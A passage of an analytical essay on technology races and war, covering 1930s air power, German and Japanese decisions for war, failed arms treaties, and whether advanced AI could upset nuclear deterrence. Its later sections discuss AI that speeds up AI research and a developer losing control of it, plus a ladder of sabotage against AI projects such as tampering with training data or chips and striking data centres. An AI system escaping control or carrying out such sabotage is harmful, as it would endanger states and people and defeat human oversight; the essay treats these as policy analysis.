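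The leader is as careful as it can be without tempting the laggard to overtake it. With a gap of 0.2, the laggard could win only by reducing its own safety below 0.05. It would then almost certainly cause a disaster, and would do no better than if it let the leader win.

When states know each other's capabilities, they can take fewer risks if the gap is wide, but they cut corners if it is narrow. When capabilities are secret, a state that knows its own capability is low takes risks because it fears it is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is more dangerous than secrecy if enmity and decisiveness are both high, and safer if decisiveness is low enough. The danger also grows if the loser can cause a disaster with its own tests, because each state then benefits less from its own caution.

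The two models seem to disagree about close races. Close races are the most dangerous in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, but Stafford and colleagues find that a race can become safer when the laggard catches up. This happens when enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology has a decent chance of winning, so that it is willing to gamble while it is behind. Once it catches up, it can deploy equally powerful technology that it understands better. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states can't learn during the race, and more safety always means less performance. Whether a close race is dangerous probably depends on whether the competitors have time to learn.

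Emery-Xu and colleagues apply their model to several historical races. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. They suggest that the United States might have been more cautious if it had known that this belief was wrong. But it learned this in 1961 and still had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so the fear of being behind cannot explain most of the build-up. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 fits their model better. The Americans learned from it that a rival they had underestimated was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent.

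### When uncertainty restrains

Uncertainty can also make governments more careful. In the first bargaining example, A makes the low offer only if it puts the chance that B is strong below 60 percent. If it puts that chance at 70 percent, it offers B 60 percent of the prize, and B accepts whether it is strong or weak. A weak B gets twice what it would have got if A had known it was weak, so weak states have good reason to keep their rivals uncertain. British governments in the 1930s were cautious partly because they overestimated German air power.

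Ambiguity can backfire. Saddam Hussein told American interrogators after his capture that he had left doubts about his weapons to deter Iran, but those doubts helped bring about the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

A government is more likely to make the safe offer, one that even the most demanding rival would accept, if it has to concede little extra. Malone and Spaniel (2021), in *High Valuations, Uncertainty, and War*, find that uncertainty about how much a rival values the prize can narrow the range of terms it might demand. The safe offer then requires a fairly small extra concession, and a government that dislikes risk will make it. Uncertainty about whether a weapon works tends to widen the range, as in the example where B's chance of winning was either 90 or 20 percent. Their result is therefore more reassuring about uncertainty over a rival's resolve than over its technology.

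The danger of a technology race depends partly on whether states are uncertain about their rivals or about the technology itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race in which states don't know even their own capability is at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own. States that don't know their own capability can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would help them, so they are reluctant to do it. Bas and Coe similarly argue that governments have little reason to fight over an invention nobody can foresee. Private information is more dangerous, especially when states expect to lose little in a war or think a small lead would be decisive.

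The atomic bomb shows how these conditions can change within a few years. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments thought a bomb was achievable, but they still didn't know how far Germany had got. By 1944 the American project was using 0.4 percent of the country's GDP. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But fear of Germany cannot fully explain the risks the Americans took, because they first tested a bomb more than two months after Germany surrendered.

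## Rearmament and new weapons before the Second World War

Aircraft improved very quickly between 1931, when Japan seized Manchuria in north-eastern China, and 1941, when it attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. In the same period, Germany and Japan each chose to go to war with richer opponents, and both governments left records of their reasons. The period is therefore a good test of whether states fight because they fear decline, and whether new weapons lead them to misjudge each other.

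### Aircraft and the fear of bombing

In early 1937 Britain's Royal Air Force received the Gloster Gladiator, a biplane fighter with a top speed of about 250 miles an hour. In August 1938 it received the Spitfire, which was about 100 miles an hour faster. Anyone who compared air forces by counting fighters treated the two as equal, although the Gladiator could barely catch the newest German bombers.

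This pace of change also put countries that rearmed early at a disadvantage. A government that bought many aircraft in 1934 appeared strong in 1936, but by 1939 many of its aircraft were outdated. Italy had one of the most admired air forces of the early 1930s, but when it entered the war in 1940 its most numerous fighter was a biplane.

In March 1935 Hitler falsely told two visiting British ministers, Sir John Simon and Anthony Eden, that Germany's new air force, the Luftwaffe, already equalled the part of the RAF based in Britain. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the Luftwaffe then had about 500 aircraft, of which only 200 were operational first-line types. The British cabinet did not know this, and within about two months it approved a plan for some 1,500 first-line aircraft. If Hitler meant to discourage Britain from competing, his claim had the opposite effect.

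Reliable figures on the Luftwaffe remained scarce. *The German Air Force*, an independent estimate made after the Munich Agreement of 1938, attributes much of the confusion to German secrecy, since Germany treated sending information about the Luftwaffe abroad as a form of high treason.

The most famous British statement about bombers comes from *A Fear for the Future* (1932), a speech to the House of Commons by Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then serving in the cabinet as Lord President of the Council. Baldwin said that "the bomber will always get through". He argued that to protect one large town, fighters would have to search sectors of up to hundreds of cubic miles, often full of cloud, for bombers flying at 20,000 feet or higher. He concluded that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed one's own.

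Airminded, a blog on the history of air power, points out that people usually quote only a couple of lines of Baldwin's speech. Much of the rest is about fear. Baldwin thought that fear of bombing might deter some people from war but was much more likely to make them want more weapons. He was also struck by the speed of air attack, which could devastate a town within five minutes of the start of a war.

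Baldwin was right that no effective defence existed in 1932, but this soon changed. In February 1935 British scientists showed that radio waves reflected from an aircraft could reveal its position. This method, later called radar, allowed controllers on the ground to direct fighters to the bombers, so the fighters no longer had to search a vast volume of sky. In March 1936 a member of parliament asked Baldwin, who was prime minister again, whether his 1932 statement still held. Hansard's *Air Defence*, the official record of the exchange, reports that he said there had been "valuable progress" but would not describe it. The public therefore went on believing that there was no effective defence after a few officials had reason to doubt it.

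Officials forecasting the effects of bombing had little evidence to use. In the First World War, German airships and aircraft dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain and killed about 1,400 people. *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), from the British government's history blog, says that most Londoners faced very little risk, but that the novelty of the raids and the danger to young children heightened the raids' effect. In 1924 the government set up a committee on air-raid precautions. Planners later estimated that each ton of bombs would cause 50 casualties, dead and wounded. This estimate was about three times the average for the First World War because the planners gave most weight to the raids on London.

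In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British military planning, assumed that a German air attack would last 60 days and might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At 50 casualties a ton, this implies about 36,000 tons of bombs. Germany dropped nearly twice that amount on the United Kingdom, about 71,000 tons, but over several years. The bombs killed about 60,000 people, a tenth of the forecast. This was less than one death per ton, compared with about 17 implied by the forecast.

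A slower attack gave people time to leave the cities and build shelters, which explains some of the difference. But the multiplier was also far too high, and nobody could check it without a war. The planners prepared for enormous numbers of dead and badly underestimated how many people would survive but lose their homes.

These fears influenced the crisis of September 1938, when Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, told his cabinet that while flying home over London from a meeting with Hitler, he had imagined a German bomber on the same course and asked himself how Britain could protect the thousands of homes below. Only a few RAF squadrons had modern fighters, and the chain of radar stations was incomplete. Within a week, Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Germany take the Sudetenland.

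The Luftwaffe could not have delivered the blow Chamberlain imagined. Germany lacked the raw materials and foreign currency to build a large force of heavy bombers, and the army competed for what was available. Medium bombers flying from German airfields would have reached London with small loads and no fighter escort. In a study that month, Luftwaffe staff concluded that the air force could not destroy Britain with the means it had. The heavy raids of 1940 came after Germany had captured airfields in France and the Low Countries.

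It is hard to know how much the mistake mattered. *Appeasement Reconsidered* (Record, 2005) counts the dread of bombing as one of many causes of British and French policy. Others include memories of the First World War, guilt over the Versailles peace treaty, distrust of the Soviet Union and Britain's commitments in the Mediterranean and East Asia. With so many reasons to avoid war, Chamberlain might have made the same decision even with a perfect estimate of the Luftwaffe. The exaggeration probably made the decision easier. It restrained Britain but not Germany, whose commanders had a better idea of what their bombers could do.

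### Hitler's timetable

On 5 November 1937 Hitler told his war minister, his foreign minister and the heads of the three armed services that Germany must go to war by 1943–45 at the latest, because afterwards it could expect "only a change for the worse". This account comes from *Summary of Hitler’s Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services* (1937), which his military adjutant, Colonel Friedrich Hossbach, wrote five days later.

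Several of his reasons concerned weapons. Germany's equipment was modern and nearly complete, so delay would allow it to become obsolete. Its "special weapons" could not stay secret for ever. Other countries were rearming, which would reduce Germany's relative strength, and were improving their defences every year against an attack they already expected. He also worried about the ageing of the Nazi movement and its leaders, a lack of fresh reserves for the army, and a food crisis that Germany might not have the foreign currency to solve.

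This is close to A's reasoning in the two-year example. It also shows how a fast-changing technology can create the fear of decline. Germany was ahead because it had rearmed first, which also meant its equipment would be the first to become outdated.

The commitment model assumes that A would prefer peace if B could promise not to exploit its future strength. Hitler, however, claimed that 85 million Germans needed more land, that neither trade nor German farms could feed them securely, and that they could get the land only by force and only in Europe. No promise about how Britain would behave in 1945 could have satisfied him.

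Hitler also intended to attack Czechoslovakia earlier if he got the chance, such as during a French civil war or a war between France and Italy. He thought a war between France and Italy was possible as early as the summer of 1938. Neither plan depended on Germany's expected decline, which therefore explains why he set a deadline but not why he wanted a war. If he had expected Germany to keep its lead for twenty years, he would probably still have attacked, perhaps with less hurry.

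Germany had also caused much of the decline that Hitler feared. Britain and France were rearming mainly because Germany had rearmed, and they would have had much less reason to continue if Germany had stopped. In the two-year example, by contrast, B grows stronger whatever A does.

Historians disagree about how literally to take the document. A. J. P. Taylor thought the meeting was largely a domestic political manoeuvre. Wright and Stafford, in *A Blueprint for World War?*, trace it to the service chiefs, who were frustrated that a steel shortage was putting rearmament far behind its targets. Hitler may have exaggerated his deadline to settle a quarrel over steel.

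Hossbach wrote that the war minister, Werner von Blomberg, and the head of the army, Werner von Fritsch, repeatedly insisted that Germany must not have to fight Britain and France. They warned that France could fight Italy and still outnumber Germany on their common border, and that the Czech fortifications were strong. Hitler answered that he was convinced Britain would stay out. Within about three months he had replaced both men and the foreign minister, who had also expressed doubts.

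Hitler went to war in September 1939, well before his deadline. That August he told his commanders that Germany's economy could hold out for only a few more years, but also that the Western leaders were weak and would probably not fight for Poland. The most important miscalculation of 1939 was therefore about British and French resolve, and no new weapon caused it. Record concludes that Hitler wanted to overthrow the European balance of power, which a settlement could only have adjusted.

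### Why Britain and France did not strike first

In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, the part of western Germany that treaties barred to them. Only three battalions crossed the Rhine, and France still had the stronger army. Winston Churchill said after the Second World War that timely action could have prevented it without a shot being fired. At first glance, Britain and France look like declining states that missed their chance to fight a preventive war.

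Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* that British leaders believed the balance of power had already shifted in Germany's favour by the time of the Rhineland crisis, and that British rearmament would reverse this by the end of the decade. They therefore saw Britain as a rising state, which would gain by waiting. On this account, appeasement, the policy of meeting Hitler's demands, was mainly a way to postpone a war that they thought was coming anyway.

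London and Berlin may have roughly agreed that the balance was moving against Germany. Hitler expected other countries to catch up by the mid-1940s, and the British hoped to do so sooner. This shared expectation would have made peace harder to keep, because it gave Germany a reason to fight before Britain was ready.

Ripsman and Levy argue that British leaders understood the threat, but Record includes a failure to understand the Nazi regime and Hitler's ambitions among the causes of appeasement. There is evidence for both views. Britain spent heavily on fighters and radar, as a government would if it expected to fight. But after first meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. Chamberlain may have been preparing for war while hoping he had prevented it.

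The model also leaves out some of Britain and France's reasons for not going to war. France had 16 coalition governments between 1932 and 1940 and did not believe it could act without Britain. British leaders doubted that a war in 1936 would solve anything, because they might defeat Germany and then face a resentful country under a settlement that few people considered legitimate. A government that expects to have to win the same war again every fifteen years has much less reason to start it than one in the model, where victory settles the dispute for good.

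Delaying war helped both sides. By the summer of 1940 the RAF had the radar chain and modern fighters it had lacked during the Munich crisis of 1938. But Germany had gained the Czech arms industry and no longer faced Czechoslovakia's army and fortifications, which had worried Hitler's generals. Three of the ten armoured divisions that attacked France in 1940 relied mainly on Czech-designed tanks. Britain probably gained in the air and lost on land, and historians still disagree about whether the delay helped it overall.

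### Japan's decision in 1941

Japanese naval planners thought that a fleet with 70 percent of the tonnage of the American navy could win a defensive battle in the western Pacific, and that a fleet with 60 percent probably could not. In late 1941 Japan had about 70 percent. But in July 1940, a month after Germany defeated France, the United States had passed a law to enlarge its navy by about 70 percent. Japan's naval staff expected its own share to fall quickly as the new American ships entered service:

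| Year | Japanese fleet as a percentage of the American fleet |
|---|---|
| Late 1941 | about 70 |
| 1942 | 65 |
| 1943 | 50 |
| 1944 | 30 |

Japan faced an even earlier deadline because of oil. It bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon ended the sales. Japan had enough oil for about two years, or less if it went to war.

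On 6 September Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, told a conference in front of the emperor that Japan's supplies were shrinking while American forces grew, and that by the second half of 1942 the United States would be hard to fight. At another conference in November the prime minister, Tojo Hideki, said he feared Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing.

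Both men mainly feared a peace in which Japan would have to do what the United States wanted, not an American invasion. This fits Fearon's account of what declining states fear.

Few Japanese leaders expected to win a long war, which makes the decision to attack puzzling. In the two-year example, a state with less than an even chance of winning never attacks, but it may do so when the future is longer. Suppose the declining state in the earlier ten-year example has a 30 percent chance of winning now and a 10 percent chance from next year onwards. War now is worth 2.5 years' revenue to it, and peace is worth at most 2.4. It attacks although it will probably lose, because its prospects in peace are even worse.

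Japan's leaders also hoped to succeed without defeating the United States completely. They planned to seize South-East Asia, with its oil, and then inflict such heavy losses on any attempt to retake it that the Americans would negotiate.

As with Germany, though, Japan's own policy partly caused the decline. Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since the clash at the Marco Polo Bridge in 1937. The United States was willing to restore trade if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina, so Japan could have had oil without a war in the Pacific, but the Japanese army refused to give up its conquests.

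The commitment problem helps explain why that offer was unattractive. The United States could have cut off the oil again in 1944 over some other demand, when its fleet would have been more than three times the size of Japan's. In November 1941 both governments considered a short truce, in which Japan would leave southern Indochina and receive some oil. The Americans dropped the idea, partly because China objected. Even a truce would have weakened Japan's position, because the United States was using the time to reinforce the Philippines.

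Japan in 1941 therefore fits the commitment model better than Germany does, but new technology contributed little to the shift in power. The United States was going to outbuild Japan because it made more than ten times as much steel, and both sides could see this years ahead. Technology had more influence on how the war began. American officers thought Pearl Harbor was too shallow for aerial torpedoes, which usually dived deep before levelling out. The Japanese navy had fitted its torpedoes with wooden fins to keep them from diving so deep.

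### How the treaties failed

Governments had tried to prevent both arms races and conquest. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan accepted limits on their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan's navy resented its smaller share, but the treaties restrained the United States most, since it could have outbuilt every other country.

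In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington naval treaty. It walked out of a naval conference in London in January 1936, after the other powers refused it equality. Japan then began to build the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, well above the old limit of 35,000. Japan's departure also released the United States from the limits, which helped produce the American building programme that frightened Japan in 1941.

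Changes in technology did strain these treaties. The negotiators of 1922 treated the battleship as the main measure of naval power. They limited the tonnage of aircraft carriers but did not try to limit aircraft, because they saw no practical way to distinguish military aviation from civil aviation. The treaty stopped the United States and Japan from completing some battleships and battlecruisers, so both countries converted some of the unfinished hulls into carriers. By 1941 aircraft from carriers could sink battleships. But Japan objected to its share of the tonnage, so even a treaty with perfect rules for carriers would probably have ended the same way.

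Technology was a bigger obstacle at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932. Baldwin thought its proposals for air disarmament were futile. He argued that if governments limited the size of aircraft, scientists would start work on a bomb the size of a walnut with the power of a large one, and that governments that abolished their air forces would still have airliners, which could carry bombs. He wanted an investigation into how to control civil aviation, but admitted that nobody quite knew what "international control" would mean.

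Some people, including Churchill, had supported the more radical solution of placing air power under international control (Trager 2022, *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*). By March 1933 Churchill was more cautious. The *Wairarapa Age*, a New Zealand newspaper, reported him telling parliament that France could not be expected to reduce its air force given the state of Europe. He still hoped for an agreement, but wanted Britain to concentrate on air defence and not rely on an agreement for its survival.

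Politics also hindered agreement in Geneva. Britain wanted to keep using bombers to police remote parts of its empire, which made it an awkward advocate of a ban. In October 1933, Germany left the conference and announced its withdrawal from the League of Nations, which was supposed to prevent aggression. The Versailles treaty already prohibited a German air force, but Germany had evaded it by secretly training pilots in the Soviet Union and designing airliners that could serve as bombers. When Germany revealed the Luftwaffe in 1935, other governments knew about the violation but did not enforce the treaty.

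The League failed over Manchuria because no other member would accept the sacrifices needed to reverse Japan's conquest, and new technology played no part in that failure. A League commission investigated the conquest, and the other members understood what had happened. In February 1933 they refused to recognise the government Japan had set up there, but Japan kept Manchuria and left the League.

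Most of these rules failed because some states wanted what the rules prohibited and others would not do what was needed to stop them. The main exception was the attempt to control aircraft, because even willing governments would have struggled to inspect every airliner and flying club in Europe.

Baldwin expected every rule restricting weapons to collapse in wartime, because anyone desperate enough would use whatever weapon he had. He was right about the bombing of cities, but the main powers in Europe did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. They had large stocks of it and feared retaliation. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. Such rules seem to have been more likely to hold when breaking them risked retaliation.

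### Whether the 1930s are a good guide to AI

Writers on AI usually refer to this history loosely. Frederick Kempe, the president of the Atlantic Council, compares AI to the industrial revolution of the late nineteenth century, which he links to both world wars. He warns that AI is moving faster and leaves leaders less time to build new institutions. The title of the *Orbis* epilogue, *Technology Acceleration Intersects the Thirty Years' Crisis* (2020), seems to echo *The Twenty Years' Crisis*, E. H. Carr's book on the years between the wars. The epilogue advises planners to expect sudden change but does not develop the comparison.

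Trager makes a narrower comparison, citing Baldwin's remark about the bomber in a discussion of autonomous weapons. He expects that in the near term such weapons will be better at attacking civilians than at protecting them. He also thinks a bloodless war of robots is unlikely, because a side losing a battle between machines might threaten people instead. The comparison is reasonable, but Baldwin's remark also shows how quickly such judgements can become outdated, since the first successful radar experiment came little more than two years after his speech.

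The 1930s are less useful as a guide to why wars start. Germany and Japan wanted to conquer their neighbours, and no major shift in technology caused this. The Depression did far more to encourage these ambitions. The Nazi party's share of the vote rose from less than 3 percent in 1928 to 37 percent in July 1932, as unemployment climbed towards six million. In Japan, the collapse of silk exports to the United States impoverished farmers and helped officers who promised prosperity through conquest. The same aircraft would probably have been much less dangerous if Germany and Japan had had different governments.

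No state had nuclear weapons before the Second World War. Harold Macmillan, later a British prime minister, recalled that people in 1938 had thought of air warfare roughly as people in the 1960s thought of nuclear war. But the bombers of 1938 could not do what people feared, and Hitler was willing to risk war with countries that had bombers. A leader considering an attack on a nuclear-armed state today faces much more certain losses, unless AI seems to offer a way to destroy or block that state's nuclear forces.

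Taking the 1930s too seriously is also dangerous. Record describes how American presidents from Truman to George W. Bush used Munich to argue for the use of force, although none of their enemies combined Hitler's ambitions with his power and appetite for risk. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Richard Perle, who chaired a Pentagon advisory board, argued that fighting Hitler in 1938 would have been better than fighting him later. A government that saw a rival's AI project in the same way could persuade itself to launch a preventive attack on a state with much more limited aims than Hitler's.

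The First World War is the main alternative example. *What the First World War Can Teach Us about Misjudging Tech* (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2020), an essay by Eugene Scherbakov, argues that technology and society had changed faster than Europe's rulers could understand. German planners counted on railways for a quick victory over France before turning to Russia. They made little allowance for machine guns, which forced both sides into trenches. Scherbakov sees a similar temptation in satellites. An army that depends on them invites a surprise attack, and attacking a satellite that also warns of nuclear missiles could look like the start of a nuclear war.

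In some respects 1914 is the better comparison. A local crisis over an assassination in Sarajevo became a general war within about six weeks, whereas Hitler decided on war before he had a pretext. Fear of decline also explains more of Germany's behaviour in 1914. German generals worried that Russia would be too strong to defeat once it completed its army reforms and new railways, which they expected by about 1917. Historians dispute how far Germany also wanted to dominate Europe, but before the war its leaders had no programme of conquest as explicit as the one Hitler described in 1937. A settlement that reassured them about Russia might have had some chance of preventing war.

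But 1914 is weaker evidence about rapid technological change. Armies had been moving troops by rail since the 1850s, and the Maxim machine gun dated from 1884. European officers had seen machine guns and trenches used in the Russo-Japanese War ten years earlier. The generals of 1914 had learned too little about their weapons despite having plenty of time to do so. The air planners of the 1930s faced something closer to the problem AI poses, since an estimate of what a bomber or a fighter could do might be out of date before the government acted on it.

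## Whether advanced AI could upset the present balance of power

In 2024 and 2025, American AI companies twice took a lead that lasted about four months. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests of mathematics and programming and which anyone could download. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google announced that their models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In November DeepSeek published a downloadable model that it said could do the same.

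These comparisons probably make Chinese developers look closer than they are. A follower already knows that what the leader did is possible, and companies choose which results to publish. Running a model for a whole army also takes far more chips than passing a test. Brundage expects other states to stay close behind the United States in AI itself, and expects computing power to be their main constraint. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened the rules, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200.

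### How fast AI is improving

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that investment in training AI systems doubled every year for nearly a decade. Nine doublings amount to about a 500-fold increase, but doubling a company's spending does not necessarily double its progress.

The growing use of AI to build AI is a more direct sign of progress. Rendall and colleagues (2026) say that coding agents, AI programs that write and test software with little supervision, are already crucial to AI engineering. They think this may be the early stage of a cycle in which each generation of AI helps build a better one.

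Forecasts vary widely. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts produced an overall estimate of a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and estimates have since moved earlier. In one collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage expects computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, while Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s and Kreps thinks it is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage also expected AI to be superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. That was too early, although the olympiad results make his optimism understandable.

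None of these figures measures military power. A medal in mathematics, for example, does not show how well a navy would find submarines. Once several countries' models get nearly full marks on a test, the scores no longer show which country is ahead.

### Possible routes to a decisive advantage

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example by suddenly destroying a country's power grid with a cyberweapon. A state with a "strategic monopoly", their term for a decisive advantage, would also have overcome nuclear deterrence. They describe several possible routes to such dominance but do not estimate how likely each one is. Fearon gives the most detailed reply, arguing that a state can escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying its enemy's weapons first or by intercepting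 almost all of them in flight.

#### AI that speeds up AI research

The most general route to upsetting the balance of power is AI that improves AI, since a state far enough ahead in AI could then pursue every other route faster. If the first new generation of AI takes twelve months to build and each generation shortens the work on the next by a fifth, the seventh takes about three months. A rival six months behind would then have gone from half a generation behind to about two. But if research problems get harder as fast as AI gets better at research, every generation still takes twelve months and the rival falls no further behind.

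For this route to work, AI systems would have to choose good experiments as well as write code, and the developer would need enough chips to run them. The developer would also have to turn its lead into weapons before rivals copied the software. Hendrycks and colleagues think that even a moderate acceleration could be enough to outpace rivals, but that a developer that let the process run at full speed would probably lose control of it. Rivals could respond by stealing the results or sabotaging the project.

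#### Cyber operations

Software doesn't have to be built in a factory, so a cyberattack could be ready sooner than a new weapon. To disarm a nuclear power this way, an attacker would have to break into the systems that carry launch orders, or the weapons themselves, and disable all of them before anyone noticed. Fearon recommends disconnecting these systems from outside networks more rigorously, and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and paper tables of random codes.

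Disconnecting a system from the internet does not fully protect it from cyberattack. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached a plant with no internet connection, probably on a memory stick. But Iran soon replaced the centrifuges. Fearon expects a cyberattack on nuclear forces to have similarly temporary effects, so the attacker would have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered.

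Cyber operations could matter more in a conventional war. A state that could find every intruder in its own networks while blinding its enemy would have a large advantage, at least at first. If both sides were equally good at this, neither could be sure that its weapons would work in a war, and Fearon thinks this uncertainty would mildly favor peace.

#### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

To destroy hidden nuclear forces, an attacker would have to find all of them and hit them at nearly the same moment. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90 percent, it would need a success rate of about 99.9 percent per launcher.

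The chances of destroying each launcher would not be independent. A breakthrough in detection might expose every launcher at once, and a single flaw in the attacker's software might leave dozens intact. The attacker could not know in advance which would happen, because nobody can rehearse such an attack. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent system could give a leader a reliable estimate of the chance of success.

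The defender also has cheap ways to make the search harder. It can build decoys, move its launchers at random, keep some bombers in the air and hide spare warheads. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow. Fearon credits this idea to Andrew Lim, his co-author on deterrence.

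These arguments apply better to large, varied forces than to small ones. Britain carries all its nuclear weapons on four submarines and usually keeps only one on patrol. An attacker that sank that submarine and bombed the port would disarm Britain, although it would still have to consider how the United States, Britain's ally, might respond. A modest improvement in detection could therefore endanger a small force like Britain's while making little difference to a larger, more varied one.

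#### Missile defence

A missile shield would have to work almost perfectly the first time anyone used it, because even a few warheads that got through could destroy cities. AI could help by tracking targets and distinguishing warheads from decoys. The attacker could respond with more decoys, or with missiles that change course unpredictably, and Fearon suspects that tracking them would soon become impossible for any computer.

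Nuclear weapons also do not have to arrive by missile. Fearon suggests that a state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes, or release underwater drones near ports. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

#### What the countermeasures would bring

If Fearon is right, AI is unlikely to give any state a decisive advantage over a well-prepared nuclear power. But some of his countermeasures would make the world more dangerous, because accidents could become more likely even if the balance of power survived. A bomb in a rented garage in a foreign city is harder to guard than one in a silo, and nobody can call back a missile that needs no contact after launch. Fearon acknowledges that an arms race to restore deterrence would also carry risks.

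His argument also assumes that defenders notice the threat and respond in time. He accepts that AI could temporarily make a first strike more promising, but still thinks a premeditated attack is unlikely. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

Rendall and colleagues object to Fearon's treatment of superintelligence. Fearon doubts that it is useful to define something nobody can yet conceive of, and he complains that discussing policy becomes pointless if AI can do anything consistent with physics. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, but biological warfare is a real danger. The reply is fair, but someone who cannot imagine an attack also cannot say how likely it is to succeed.

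Advanced AI could shift the balance of power without threatening nuclear deterrence. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win such a crisis even if it is weaker. Better AI would help a state win conventional wars, such as those against countries without nuclear weapons or over territory that no nuclear power considers vital.

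Many analysts worry about Taiwan because it is unclear how much risk the United States would accept to defend it. If China were first to use AI to find and hit American bases, ships and aircraft in the western Pacific, it might expect to win quickly. But Fearon guesses that the technology will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground or water where sensors can detect them.

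### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that took these routes seriously and saw a rival ahead on them would be in the position of the declining state in the two-year example. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to consider sabotage before war. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. No state makes a bid for AI dominance because each expects its rivals to wreck the attempt.

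Rivals of the leading state would have two reasons to intervene. If that state kept control of a superintelligence, it could use it against them, and if it lost control, the system could threaten everybody. The second reason would remain even if the leading state's good intentions were beyond doubt.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible actions:

- Spies break into developers' phones and messages to learn how far a project has got.
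- Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with training data or make chips fail, so that the finished system disappoints.
- Hackers openly attack data centres, their cooling systems or nearby power plants.
- Missiles or bombs destroy data centres or the plants that power them.
- The attacker threatens or strikes targets unrelated to AI.

They doubt that a leading state could protect itself by building data centres underground. Construction would take three to five times as long as it does for an ordinary data centre and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage the project.

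They also think governments should deliberately preserve this vulnerability, as the superpowers did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. States would agree to build data centres far from cities, leave them unfortified, and make clear which actions would provoke which response. Inspections would help rivals distinguish an attempt to build superintelligence from a data centre used to answer customers' questions.

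#### Why the threat may not be credible

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a weakness. A nuclear explosion on a city is unmistakable, whereas a government would have to judge when a rival's research had become intolerable. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary by researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, criticised the proposal soon after it appeared.

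*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the three, restates the main objections. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to have good enough intelligence about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

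Supporters of MAIM could answer that an attacker wouldn't need to hit hundreds of targets if only a few sites can train the most advanced systems. But a threatened state would then have good reason to spread the work over many sites. Cyberattacks don't need to destroy buildings, but they make poor threats because an attacker who reveals how it would get in gives the target a chance to shut it out. Covert sabotage may therefore delay a project without deterring anyone from starting one.

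Mueller also notes that defences usually discourage attacks by making success unlikely, but this works only if an attack takes substantial resources. Some attacks on AI, such as bribing an employee or hacking, could take so few that a rival would try them even with a tiny chance of success. The victim might not be able to prove who was responsible, making it harder to threaten retaliation. It seems quite possible that states will repeatedly sabotage each other's projects without either stopping the race or starting a war.

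### Whether a race would provoke war

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race for superintelligence are also reasons against one. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia should regard an American project as a threat to their survival, and they might consider a limited attack less dangerous than waiting.

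Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions, and they find problems with each:

- Its rivals don't realise how much superintelligence matters. In that case they aren't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- It hides how close it is to success. This would be difficult, because a large project needs unusual amounts of electricity, chips and staff.
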